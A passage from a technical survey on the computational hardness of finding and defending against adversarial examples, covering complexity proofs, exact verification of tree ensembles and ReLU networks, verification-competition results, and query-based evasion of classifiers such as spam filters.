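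The proof uses the network with four ReLUs per clause from the previous section. A threshold halfway between the network's maxima for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas leaves a margin of 1/6 on each side, regardless of the number of clauses m. But the number of noisy weights grows with m, so their combined effect would eventually exceed this margin. Soltanalian therefore uses the formulas from Håstad's theorem, for which the maximum is either m/3 or at most 0.3m, leaving a margin of m/60 on each side.

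The remaining step is to bound how far the noise can move the output. All inputs lie between 0 and 1, so an error of size e in a hidden neuron's weight or bias changes that neuron's output by at most e. The output weights are at most 2 in size, so the network's output changes by at most 2e. Adding up such bounds over all the weights and biases gives a total of at most 23m times the average error. Gaussian noise has an average size of about 0.8 standard deviations, so the total is about 23m × 0.8 × 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.009m, less than the margin of m/60 ≈ 0.017m. For large m, the total is rarely far from its average. The noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the formulas of 64 or more clauses in the proof. An exact algorithm that was fast on noisy networks would therefore solve Håstad's problem with high probability.

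With the fixed margin of 1/6, the same estimate fails at around 19 clauses. Soltanalian compared the two cases numerically, using copies of the eight-clause formula that no assignment satisfies. When the margin grew with the number of copies, the bound allowed noise of about 0.0011 for both one copy and 128 copies. When the margin stayed fixed, the allowed noise fell to 0.0000085 for 128 copies. These bounds are conservative. In simulations that computed the exact maximum after adding noise, networks built from 128 copies still gave the right answer about 99% of the time at a noise level of 0.042, which is 86 times the level in the theorem.

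But the adversary still chooses the formula, and ordinary training doesn't start from a network that encodes one. Soltanalian notes that the theorem doesn't predict running times on trained networks. The theorem also doesn't rule out fast exact algorithms when a network has few inputs, when few of its neurons can switch between active and inactive, or when training produces wide margins.

### A fast attack when features are independent

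Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that a polynomial-time attack exists for every classifier under two conditions. The features must be statistically independent of one another, which makes their joint distribution a product distribution, and the classifier must already make some mistakes on ordinary inputs. If it mislabels a fraction μ of them, the attack turns at least a fraction ρ of all inputs into mislabeled ones. With n features, the average number that it changes is at most

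$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

For fixed μ and ρ this grows like √n, so the share of features that the attack has to change shrinks as n grows.

An example shows where the √n comes from. Suppose a message has 10,000 yes-or-no features, each independently "yes" with probability 1/2, and a filter mislabels exactly the messages with more than 5,100 yeses. The number of yeses has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50, so the filter mislabels about 2% of messages. About 98% of messages have at least 4,900 yeses, so changing about 200 features, or 2% of them, is enough to turn almost any message into one the filter mislabels.

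In general the attacker doesn't know where the errors are. The attack goes through the features in order, estimating the chance that the classifier will make a mistake if the remaining features take random values. It does this by drawing random values for those features and testing the classifier on the results. If some value of the next feature would raise the chance by at least a step size τ, the attack chooses that value. If the feature's current value would lower the chance by at least τ, the attack replaces it with a better one. Otherwise it leaves the feature alone.

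Random values leave the chance of a mislabeled input unchanged on average, while each replacement makes it at least τ higher than it would otherwise be. The chance starts at μ and can't exceed 1, so the expected number of replacements is at most about (1 − μ)/τ. Each feature the attack leaves alone moves the chance by less than τ. If τ is small compared with μ/√n, these random movements rarely add up to a fall of μ. Once every feature has its final value, the chance is either 0 or 1, so the input is mislabeled unless the chance has fallen to 0.

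The guarantee is weak for inputs of ordinary size. For μ = 5% and ρ = 99%, the formula allows about 92,000 changes to an input with a million features, or about 9% of them. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, it allows about 2,600 changes, which is more than the number of pixels, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee also weakens as the classifier gets more accurate. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) points out that the result does not settle what happens when the initial error is as small as 1/n.

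Neighboring pixels and words in a sentence are far from independent, so the theorem doesn't cover photographs or real email. It also limits how many features the attacker changes (L0), and the result doesn't extend to limits on how much each feature changes (L∞). An attack counts as successful if the classifier mislabels the modified input, even if the changes have altered the correct label. But a spammer gains nothing by turning an advertisement into a legitimate message that the filter blocks. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that a similar argument gives attacks that change the classifier's output, whatever the correct label is.

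### One gradient step against a random network

Another way to study typical networks is to draw the weights at random, as programmers do before training starts. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the score

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\,\psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\,\psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

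The network has k hidden neurons, each of which applies a function ψ, such as max(0, z). Each output sign a is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each weight vector w is Gaussian with a length of about 1. The input x has d features and length √d. By the theorem, a single step along the gradient if the score is negative, or against it if the score is positive, changes the sign of the score with high probability. The length of this step doesn't grow with d. An input with 10,000 features has length 100, so a step of length 2 would change it by 2%.

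This is because these networks are almost linear near a typical input. For a linear filter, the L2 distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. For a nearly linear score, the gradient takes the place of the weight vector. In a random network, the score and the length of the gradient are typically around 1. The gradient also barely changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the linear formula remains accurate all the way to the boundary. But in the network that encodes a formula, the slope near the starting point doesn't depend on which variables the formula negates.

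For ReLU networks, the proof requires at least about log² d times as many neurons as features, and allows up to a number that grows almost exponentially in a small power of d. Daniely and Schacham had earlier proved that gradient descent with several steps succeeds when there are far fewer neurons than features, so the two results leave a small gap where the numbers are similar. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues also found that one direction, the sum of all the vectors aw, works for almost every input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the one-step result to a wider range of functions ψ.

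Computing an exact attack on a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard in the worst case, but one gradient step fools almost every random network of this kind. We can therefore infer very little about a typical network from NP-hardness. But random networks don't perform any useful task, and training changes how networks respond to attacks. For example, training on attacked inputs can produce networks that resist one-step attacks, although attacks with more steps still succeed against some of them.

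### Protecting a classifier with digital signatures

An attacker with unlimited computing time could break any encryption scheme that uses a short key for long messages, so cryptographers rely on computational hardness for security. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to evasion in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. Their construction starts from a classifier that an attacker can fool by changing a few bits. It produces a related task in which adversarial examples still exist but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time attacker can find them.

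The main tool is the digital signature. The signer has a secret signing key and a matching public verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check a signature, but only someone with the signing key can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message.

In the simplest version of the construction, every message comes with a short signature, which the new classifier checks first. If the signature is invalid, the classifier flags the message as tampered with. Otherwise, it runs the original classifier. Changing only the signature gains an attacker nothing, because the message and its correct label stay the same, so the attacker has to change the message and forge a signature for it. With unlimited time, the attacker could try every possible signature until one passed, and because signatures are short, the forgery would change few additional bits.

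This version has two flaws. The learner needs the verification key, which is not part of the training examples, and nobody can generate new examples without the secret signing key. Garg and colleagues therefore create a new pair of keys for every message and attach the verification key to the message along with the signature. But the attacker could then replace the verification key with their own and sign the changed message. To prevent this, the construction encodes the verification key with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the right key can be recovered even after a certain fraction of the encoded bits are changed.

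Suppose the encoded key has 10,000 bits, the code can correct 1,000 errors, and the signature has 500 bits. Suppose also that 5 changes to a particular message are enough to fool the original classifier. An attacker with unlimited time then needs at most 505 changes. A polynomial-time attacker with a budget of 1,000 changes has almost no chance of succeeding, except on messages that the original classifier already gets wrong.

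The signature's protection depends on what the attacker can alter. An attacker who can change enough of the input can overwrite the key and sign anything. A spammer writes the whole message and can generate a valid pair of keys for it, so the signature only protects against tampering after signing. If a camera signed its photographs, the signatures would protect the files, but not against someone who put a sticker on a road sign before the camera took the picture. The classifier also flags every change to a signed message, including harmless ones, so it is no better at recognizing spam.

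Garg and colleagues constructed a task for classifiers that can't flag an input and have to choose a label. Each input contains n copies of a signature, which is valid if the label is 1 and invalid if it is 0, and the classifier returns 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker would have to damage every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, which exceeds the budget, or forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1. A polynomial-time attacker therefore almost never succeeds, while an attacker with unlimited time can fool the classifier on half of the inputs.

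These constructions don't contradict the attack on product distributions, because a signature depends on the message and so the features are not independent.

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose attackers with unlimited time succeed noticeably more often against some classifier than polynomial-time attackers do. Then there is an efficient way to generate formulas that are almost always satisfiable but that no efficient algorithm can solve with more than negligible probability. The method is to train the classifier, draw an input, write "an adversarial example exists within the budget" as a formula, and combine many such formulas to widen the gap between the two success rates. The proof assumes that new inputs are easy to generate. So even if P ≠ NP, hardness may not help defenders, because they also need hard instances that can be generated efficiently. Garg and colleagues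 left open whether hardness can protect a natural task such as image classification.

### Attackers need one input and defenders need all of them

An attacker faces a finished classifier and looks for one input. A defender who is training a classifier looks for parameters θ that leave no such input. With B(x, ε) for the set of inputs within ε of x, the two questions are:

$$\text{attack:} \quad \exists\, x' \in B(x, \varepsilon): \; f_\theta(x') \neq f_\theta(x)$$

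$$\text{defense:} \quad \exists\, \theta \;\; \forall\, x' \in B(x, \varepsilon): \; f_\theta(x') = f_\theta(x)$$

Here f gives the label, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". Marro and Lombardi placed the attack in NP but the defense in the presumably harder class Σ2P because the defense has an extra ∀. Even checking one proposed set of parameters is coNP-complete, since it requires ruling out every attack in B(x, ε).

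Their proof again encodes a formula in a network, but some of the variables are now parameters and the rest are inputs. The classifier returns label 0 at the starting input, and elsewhere it returns label 1 if the formula is true. The defender therefore wants parameters that keep the formula false whatever the attacker does. Take one parameter θ and one input y, both true or false, and the formula

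(θ or y) and (θ or not y)

If θ is false, this reduces to "y and not y", which is never true, so the defender wins. Now change it to

(θ or y) and (not θ or not y)

The attacker can make this true by setting y to the opposite of θ, so no parameter value is robust. With 100 binary parameters and 100 binary input features, an attacker searches up to 2¹⁰⁰ inputs for one that works, while the defender has to search up to 2¹⁰⁰ parameter settings for one that withstands all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

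A defender could set every weight to zero, making the classifier perfectly robust because its answer never changes. Such a classifier is too inaccurate to be useful, but the theorem makes no assumption about accuracy. Instead, the theorem excludes it by specifying which parameter settings are allowed, and in the proof only the θ variables can vary.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defenses. They argue by analogy with logic, where "exists, for all" problems are much harder in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems. The analogy is reasonable, but the theorem concerns the worst case, and it doesn't imply that attacking a particular defended network is easy, since that is also NP-hard in the worst case. Attackers have other advantages that could produce the same pattern. They can study the finished model and concentrate on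 one input at a time, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. Marro and Lombardi list these advantages, which they say lack a formal treatment.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

The asymmetry applies to defenders who try to make a classifier robust during training. Marro and Lombardi showed that a defender can reverse it by waiting to act until an input arrives. Their method, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on each input. If the attack finds a point within distance ε that the classifier labels differently, the system flags the input and passes it to a person or a slower, more robust model. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

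This works because distance is symmetric. If an attacker changes the label by moving x to a point x' at most ε away, then x is also within ε of x' and has a different label. The check on x' therefore finds x and flags x'.

For example, in the linear filter with weights (3, 4), a message with score s lies |s|/5 from the boundary in L2, so with ε = 1 the check flags every message with a score between −5 and 5. The spam message with a score of 10 is 2 units from the boundary, but to reach the inbox without a flag, the spammer must now bring its score below −5, which takes a change of more than 3 units.

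An attacker with a budget ε' larger than ε has to find an input that the classifier gets wrong and whose neighbors within ε all receive the same wrong label:

$$\exists\, x' \in B(x, \varepsilon') : \; f(x') \neq f(x) \;\text{ and }\; \forall\, x'' \in B(x', \varepsilon): \; f(x'') = f(x')$$

The attacker's question now has the form "exists, for all", and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is Σ2P-complete for ReLU networks. Running the check is only as hard as an ordinary exact attack. The completeness result is again a worst-case one. Marro and Lombardi expect the check to be easy to fool if ε' is much larger than ε, and for the linear filter the check is easy to fool at any budget.

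The check also flags honest inputs that lie close to the boundary, because it flags every input at which the classifier is not robust. In the earlier test set of 100 messages, an approximate attack flipped 35 correctly labeled ones and certificates covered 40 others. An exact check would flag the 35, pass the 40, and might flag any number of the remaining 25. It would therefore flag between 35 and 60 messages before any attacker had touched them. An attacker who only wants to overload the human reviewers could also push more messages close to the boundary.

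For this reason, Marro and Lombardi describe Counter-Attack as a complement to robust training. Counter-Attack also requires an exact attack on every input, which is slow for all but small networks. An approximate attack is faster and every flag it raises is still justified, but it fails to flag an adversarial input whenever it misses the nearby input with a different label. A method that computes lower bounds on the distance to the nearest such input can instead flag inputs where the classifier is robust. On small networks, a pool of approximate attacks came within a few percent of the true distance on average, so an approximate check may work well there, though without a guarantee.

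### When a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) considered four possible explanations for why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one is computationally intractable even with enough data, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

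Evidence suggests that learning a robust classifier does not require too much data. If a finite set of candidates contains a robust classifier, a learner can test every candidate on attacked training examples and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2ᵈ candidates, the number of examples is proportional to d, but testing every candidate takes time exponential in d.

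They also constructed a task for which finding a robust classifier appears to be intractable. The inputs have d features and a length of about √d. An algorithm can quickly learn a simple linear classifier for the task, but that classifier isn't robust. A classifier that withstands large changes also exists, and a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to find it. But finding a classifier that withstands even small changes takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm in the statistical query model. Algorithms in this model have no access to individual examples, only to slightly inaccurate averages over the data, such as the average gradient of the loss. Most common learning methods, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this description.

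The construction hides the useful information in a few random directions. In all other directions, the data are Gaussian noise. In the hidden directions, the two classes are far apart, but many of their moments (the mean, the variance and higher-order averages) match those of a Gaussian. An algorithm that uses only averages of the data therefore learns almost nothing about where the hidden directions are, even if those averages are exponentially precise.

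Marro and Lombardi's theorem allows an arbitrary network and asks for robustness at a single input. Here the learner may use any classifier and the examples come from a fixed distribution, so the result is closer to ordinary machine learning. The task is still artificial, and some algorithms, such as nearest neighbor, fall outside the statistical query model. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn believe the task is hard for those algorithms too, but couldn't prove it.

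Garg and colleagues later combined their signatures with tasks that are hard to learn robustly. In the resulting task, any classifier learned in polynomial time is vulnerable to an attacker with unlimited time, even though a classifier exists that resists every polynomial-time attacker within the budget.

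## When can the best attack be found exactly?

Despite the hardness results, the best attack can be found exactly in two situations. Some classifiers have enough structure for a polynomial-time algorithm to find it. For the rest, a solver can search the space of possible attacks, skipping the parts it can rule out. This search takes exponential time in the worst case but often finishes quickly on small models.

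### Convex, concave and quadratic scores

Convex scores are the next simplest case after linear scores, which have a formula for the nearest adversarial example. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so a point that is lowest among its neighbors is lowest overall. Suppose an intrusion detector flags traffic whose features lie more than a distance r from c, the average of normal traffic. Its score, the distance to c minus r, is convex, and the attacker's best L2 move is straight toward c. For other convex scores, small downhill steps within the budget lead to the lowest score in reach. These steps require continuous features. When features can take only certain values, even a linear score can be hard to attack, as Dalvi and colleagues showed for naive Bayes.

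A concave score is dome-shaped, so following it downhill can miss the lowest point. But its lowest value within an L1 or L∞ budget always lies at a corner of the allowed set. An L1 budget allows only two corners per feature, where that feature alone is raised or lowered by the full budget. For an image of 784 pixels, the attacker can test all 1,568 corners. An L∞ budget has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and the problem becomes NP-hard. The MAX-CUT network described earlier is an example, since maximizing a convex function is the same as minimizing a concave one.

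The norm also matters for quadratic scores, which add products of two features to a linear score. Under L2, the attacker can rotate the axes to eliminate the products of different features. A one-dimensional search then finds the single unknown number that determines the best change. Under L∞, quadratic scores can encode MAX-CUT too, by summing (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the edges of the graph. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this case with a weaker guarantee. For a budget ε and d features, the algorithm either proves that no adversarial example exists within ε or finds one within a constant times ε√(log d).

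### Trees that the attacker can treat separately

An attacker can find the best attack on a single decision tree by checking every leaf. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, such as all those with x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ > 5. To move the input (12, 3) into this box, the attacker lowers x₁ by 2 and raises x₂ by just over 2, an L1 distance of just over 4. The best attack is the shortest move into a leaf with the wrong label. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) find it for any Lp norm in time proportional to the number of nodes, using an algorithm that updates the distance as it moves down the tree.

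In an ensemble, the attacker has to choose a leaf in every tree. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have about 10¹²⁰ combinations, many of them impossible because the leaves' boxes don't overlap. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with x₁ = 11 and a budget of 2. One tree changes its vote if x₁ falls to 10 and another if x₁ rises above 12, so the attacker can flip either vote but not both.

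They avoid such conflicts with a condition they call large spread. If two trees test the same feature, their thresholds must be more than twice the budget apart. Thresholds of 12 and 17 satisfy this for a budget of 2, because no value of x₁ is within 2 of both. The attacker can therefore use each feature against at most one tree, and attacks on different trees never interfere. Under L0, which allows changes of any size, the condition means that no two trees may share a feature.

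If the ensemble takes a majority vote, the attacker computes the smallest attack that flips each tree's vote, sorts these attacks by size, and combines the smallest ones until they flip a majority. With five trees whose attacks have L1 sizes 1, 2, 2, 4 and 7, flipping three votes takes a combined attack of size 5. Most of the running time is spent traversing the trees, so the check takes little more than linear time.

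### The best attack as a knapsack problem

Boosted ensembles add up the trees' scores instead of counting votes, so attacking some trees helps the attacker more than attacking others. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) showed that finding the best attack on a large-spread boosted ensemble is a knapsack problem, in which one chooses the items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each tree is an item whose value is the amount by which attacking it lowers the total score, and whose weight is the size of the change to the input that the attack requires.

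Suppose the L1 budget is 5 and three trees offer these attacks:

| Tree | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.3 |
| B | 3 | 0.4 |
| C | 4 | 0.6 |

A greedy attacker, who takes the largest gain first, picks C for a gain of 0.6 and has 1 unit left, too little for A or B. Attacking A and B instead uses exactly 5 units and gains 0.7. If the classifier's score is 0.65 above the threshold, the optimal attack succeeds, but a tester who relied on the greedy attack would wrongly call the input safe.

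Choosing by gain per unit of cost doesn't reliably help, because A and C tie at 0.15 and starting with C again leads to 0.6. This rule is optimal for a linear score with continuous features, where the attacker can use the whole budget on the best feature, but here completing only part of an attack on a tree gains nothing.

Dynamic programming finds the optimum by solving the problem for every smaller budget and adding one tree at a time:

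| Trees available | Budget 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

For each entry, the algorithm takes the better of two options. It can leave the new tree alone and copy the entry above, or attack the tree and add its gain to the best result for the remaining budget. With A and B available and a budget of 5, attacking B gains 0.4 and leaves 2 units, which is enough to gain another 0.3 from A. Real trees have several leaves that use different amounts of the budget and give different gains, so the algorithm tries each leaf but allows only one per tree.

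### Why the norm decides the difficulty

Under L∞, the attacker can use the full budget on each tree, because attacks on different trees use different features. If the costs in the example were L∞ costs, each would be within the budget of 5, and the attacker could carry out all three attacks for a total gain of 1.3. To find the best attack on a large-spread ensemble, the attacker picks the most valuable reachable leaf in each tree, which takes only linear time.

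Under L1, the sizes of the changes add up, and under L2, their squares do. With L2, B and C together stay within the attacker's limit, since √(3² + 4²) = 5, and give a gain of 1.0, but all three trees would exceed it. The attacker therefore has to choose among the trees. Calzavara and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard by a reduction from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up exactly to a target.

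For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, the reduction creates one tree per number, each with its own feature. Attacking the tree for 3 gains 3 and uses slightly less than 3 of the L1 budget, and likewise for the others. The budget and the required gain are both 8. The differences between gain and budget used add up to less than 1, so any selection summing to 9 or more exceeds the budget, and any selection summing to less than 8 gains too little. An attack therefore exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to 8, as 3 and 5 do.

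The dynamic program doesn't contradict this result, because its table needs a column for every possible budget. A budget of 5 in steps of 0.001 needs about 5,000 columns, and each further decimal place multiplies that by ten. An algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial when its running time depends on the size of the numbers in this way, and not just on how many digits they have. When the costs have too many digits, a defender can round them down and the budget up. The check may then report attacks that exceed the real budget, but it won't miss any that fall within it.

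The NP-hardness theorem also covers L0, but that part looks doubtful. An L0 budget never needs to exceed the number of features, so the dynamic program's table stays small and it runs in polynomial time. The reduction for L0 creates s features for each number s, which is exponentially many in the number of digits of s.

Calzavara and colleagues trained large-spread ensembles with a version of the boosting library LightGBM, modified to skip thresholds too close to those in earlier trees. On two image datasets and a spam web page dataset, these ensembles were at most 3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. For 500 images of clothing under the largest L∞ budget, the exact check took 4 seconds, while an existing exact tool took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On handwritten digits, the existing tool was at least as fast as the new check.

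The speed also made the measurements more precise. On the spam pages, the existing tool hit its 10-second limit on so many inputs that it could only place the ordinary ensemble's robust accuracy between 61% and 97%. The large-spread ensemble's robust accuracy could be computed exactly, and was 96%. A model that is easier to check can still be less robust, though. For clothing images under the largest L1 budget, the large-spread ensemble's robust accuracy was 66%, compared with 72% for the ordinary one.

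### Exact solvers for ordinary tree ensembles

For ensembles without this structure, Kantchelian and colleagues express the search for the nearest adversarial example as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers have handled these programs for decades.

The program has a 0-or-1 variable for every test in the ensemble, such as "x₁ < 2". Constraints keep these variables consistent with one another. If p₁ stands for "x₁ < 2" and p₂ for "x₁ < 5", the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ excludes the impossible case where only "x₁ < 2" is true. Each leaf also has a variable for whether the input reaches it. Further constraints ensure that the input reaches exactly one leaf per tree and that this leaf agrees with the tests on the path to it. Finally, the values of the leaves reached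 must add up to a score with the wrong sign.

The distance is also linear in the test variables. If x₁ starts at 3, it needs no change to stay between 2 and 5, a change of 1 to go below 2, and a change of 2 to reach 5. The expression 2 − 2p₂ + p₁ equals this change in all three cases. Adding such expressions over the features gives the L1 distance, and other weights give L0 or the square of L2. For L∞, one more variable bounds the change in every feature.

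Kantchelian and colleagues used this method to compare models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, on 100 test images that every model classified correctly. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a random forest of 80 trees had error rates of 0.25% or less but were the easiest models to evade under all four norms. Linear classifiers had an error rate of 1.5% and needed larger changes. The distances for these models are exact, as are those for a classifier that takes the maximum of several linear scores. The researchers had only approximate attacks for a neural network and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. The support vector machine appeared the hardest to evade, but an exact attack might have found smaller changes.

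The researchers had trained one boosted ensemble on attacked images, and the solver was still searching for the best attack on it after a day on a six-core processor. They instead used the best attack the solver found within an hour when started from the result of an approximate attack.

### Exact solvers for ReLU networks

ReLU networks allow a similar translation. For a neuron with input z and output y = max(0, z), suppose z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. With a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, four constraints describe the neuron exactly:

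$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a)$$

The constraints force a neuron's output y to equal its input z if the binary variable a is 1, and to equal 0 if a is 0. A neuron whose input can't change sign within the budget doesn't need this variable, so tight bounds l and u on the inputs make the program much smaller. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake built the tool MIPVerify on this idea and described it in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019). For one network that recognizes handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the others had none, so the robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%.

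Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking every combination of active and inactive neurons. They first quickly compute a lower bound on the score, which may be below the true minimum. If the bound is positive, no attack exists. Otherwise, they choose a neuron, treat its active and inactive cases separately, and compute a better bound for each.

Take a network with one input x between −2 and 2, three ReLUs, and the score

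$$f(x) = 1.2 + 2\max(0, x) + 2\max(0, -x) - \max(0, x+1)$$

The attacker wants a negative score. The lowest value is 0.2, at x = 0, so no attack exists. To try to prove this, a solver can replace each ReLU with a straight line that never makes the score higher. The line 0.75(x + 2) lies on or above max(0, x + 1) on the whole range. If the solver replaces the other two ReLUs with zero, the score is at least 1.2 − 0.75(x + 2), which falls to −1.8 at x = 2. The line 0.375x also never lies above max(0, x), and using it instead of zero cancels the terms with x and raises the bound to −0.3. This bound is still negative, so it doesn't rule out an attack.

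The solver now splits on the last ReLU. If it is active, its output is exactly x + 1, and replacing max(0, x) with the line 0.5x gives a lower bound of 0.2 on the score. If it is inactive, its output is 0 and the score is at least 1.2. Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof, although three ReLUs have up to eight activation patterns.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, works this way. The α stands for the slopes of the lines, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent. The β stands for multipliers that bring the conditions from earlier splits into the bound, a method Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021 as β-CROWN. Graphics processors can compute the bounds for many branches at once.

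### How far exact solvers reach

The developers of these tools compete every year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. In each task, a tool must either find an input that violates a given property or prove that none exists. The time limits within a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours, which allows 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes each. In the 2025 competition, which had 25 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT second (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

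It won again in 2026, when 13 tools took part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, a tool that its developers wrote with the AI coding assistant Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108. The results varied widely by benchmark:

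| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per task | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | about 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |

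Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Some of the tasks in those tests originally took days or never finished, but α,β-CROWN now solves many of them in about two seconds.

The 3-SAT benchmark consists of artificial networks like those in the hardness proofs. Four tools solved every instance, including those with 100 variables. Random formulas of this size are also easy for modern SAT solvers, so this result is consistent with NP-hardness.

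The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. In some of the VGG-16 tasks, the attacker can change only one pixel, so few neurons can switch on or off. The CIFAR-100 tasks are harder than average because the benchmark's organizers removed images that a simple bound could already certify.

A separate experiment shows how much computing time it can take to evaluate whole test sets. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks ran out of time, with the share per network ranging from 1.3% to 14.3%. For the network with the most timeouts, the tool certified 60.3% of the images, so the robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%. That network's timeouts alone used more than 16 days of computing time.

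Exactness also depends on the solver having no bugs and making no rounding errors. In the 2026 verification competition, the organizers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers and one of α,β-CROWN's as incorrect. They have no simple way to check a claimed proof. On a benchmark of 200 tasks with small vision transformers, the tool ACT declared every task safe and received full points because no other tool found a counterexample. The next best tool proved only 123 tasks safe.

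### Attackers who can only send queries

All these methods need the classifier's parameters, but a spammer may only be able to send test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek asked how many such queries an attacker needs to find an evasion whose cost is close to the minimum.

For a linear filter with yes-or-no features and equal costs, their algorithm starts from any message that passes and lists how it differs from the spammer's own message. It undoes a change whenever the message still passes without it, and replaces two changes with a single new one whenever the message still passes after the swap. Suppose the spammer must lower the score by 10 and has made three changes worth 4 each. Undoing one would leave only 8, but replacing two of them with a change worth 7 gives 11, so two changes are enough.

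The earlier approximation ratio of 2 follows because, once neither step works any longer, any unused change is worth less than any two current changes together. If an attack with fewer than half as many changes existed, the spammer could match each of its changes with one or two current ones worth at least as much, and would have a current change left over. The current attack would still work without that change, so the algorithm would already have undone it. The number of queries is polynomial, but in the worst case trying all the replacements takes on the order of d⁴ queries for d features, which is far too many for a large vocabulary.

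With continuous features and an L1 cost, the best attack on a linear filter changes a single feature, so the spammer can find it by a binary search along each feature. Nelson and colleagues extended this idea to convex-inducing classifiers, where either the flagged or the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

If the set of flagged messages is convex, the attacker can pick a distance c and test the 2d messages that change one of the original message's d features by c in either direction. If one passes, it is an evasion at L1 distance c. If the filter flags all of them, convexity means it also flags every message within L1 distance c of the original. The attacker then repeats the test with a smaller or larger c. With 1,000 features and a minimum distance known to be between 1 and 1,000, the attacker can get within 1% of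 the minimum in about 10 rounds of 2,000 queries, without reconstructing the decision boundary.

If the accepted set is convex instead, testing the corners isn't enough, because the accepted set may touch the region of cost c between the corners. Nelson and colleagues handle this case with random walks through the accepted set, starting from a message that passes. This method takes many more queries, but the number is still polynomial.

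When attacks are measured by L2 distance and the flagged set is convex, the corners give a much weaker guarantee. If the filter flags all 2d corners at distance c, that rules out only attacks of L2 length up to c/√d. With 10,000 features, the upper and lower bounds on the shortest attack's length can differ by a factor of 100. To do better, the attacker needs enough flagged queries around the starting message that their convex hull contains almost the whole ball of radius c. For any fixed approximation ratio, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

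## How do approximate attacks search, and how close do they come to the optimum?

Exact attacks take too long on most neural networks in use. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), mixed-integer programs reach their limits at a few thousand ReLU units. For larger networks, both attackers and the researchers who test the networks use approximate search instead. Most approximate methods start at or near the original input and change it step by step, following the slope of the score.

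### One gradient step

The gradient of a score is the list of its slopes, one for each feature. The backpropagation algorithm computes all of them in a single backward pass through the network, so a gradient takes little more computation than a prediction.

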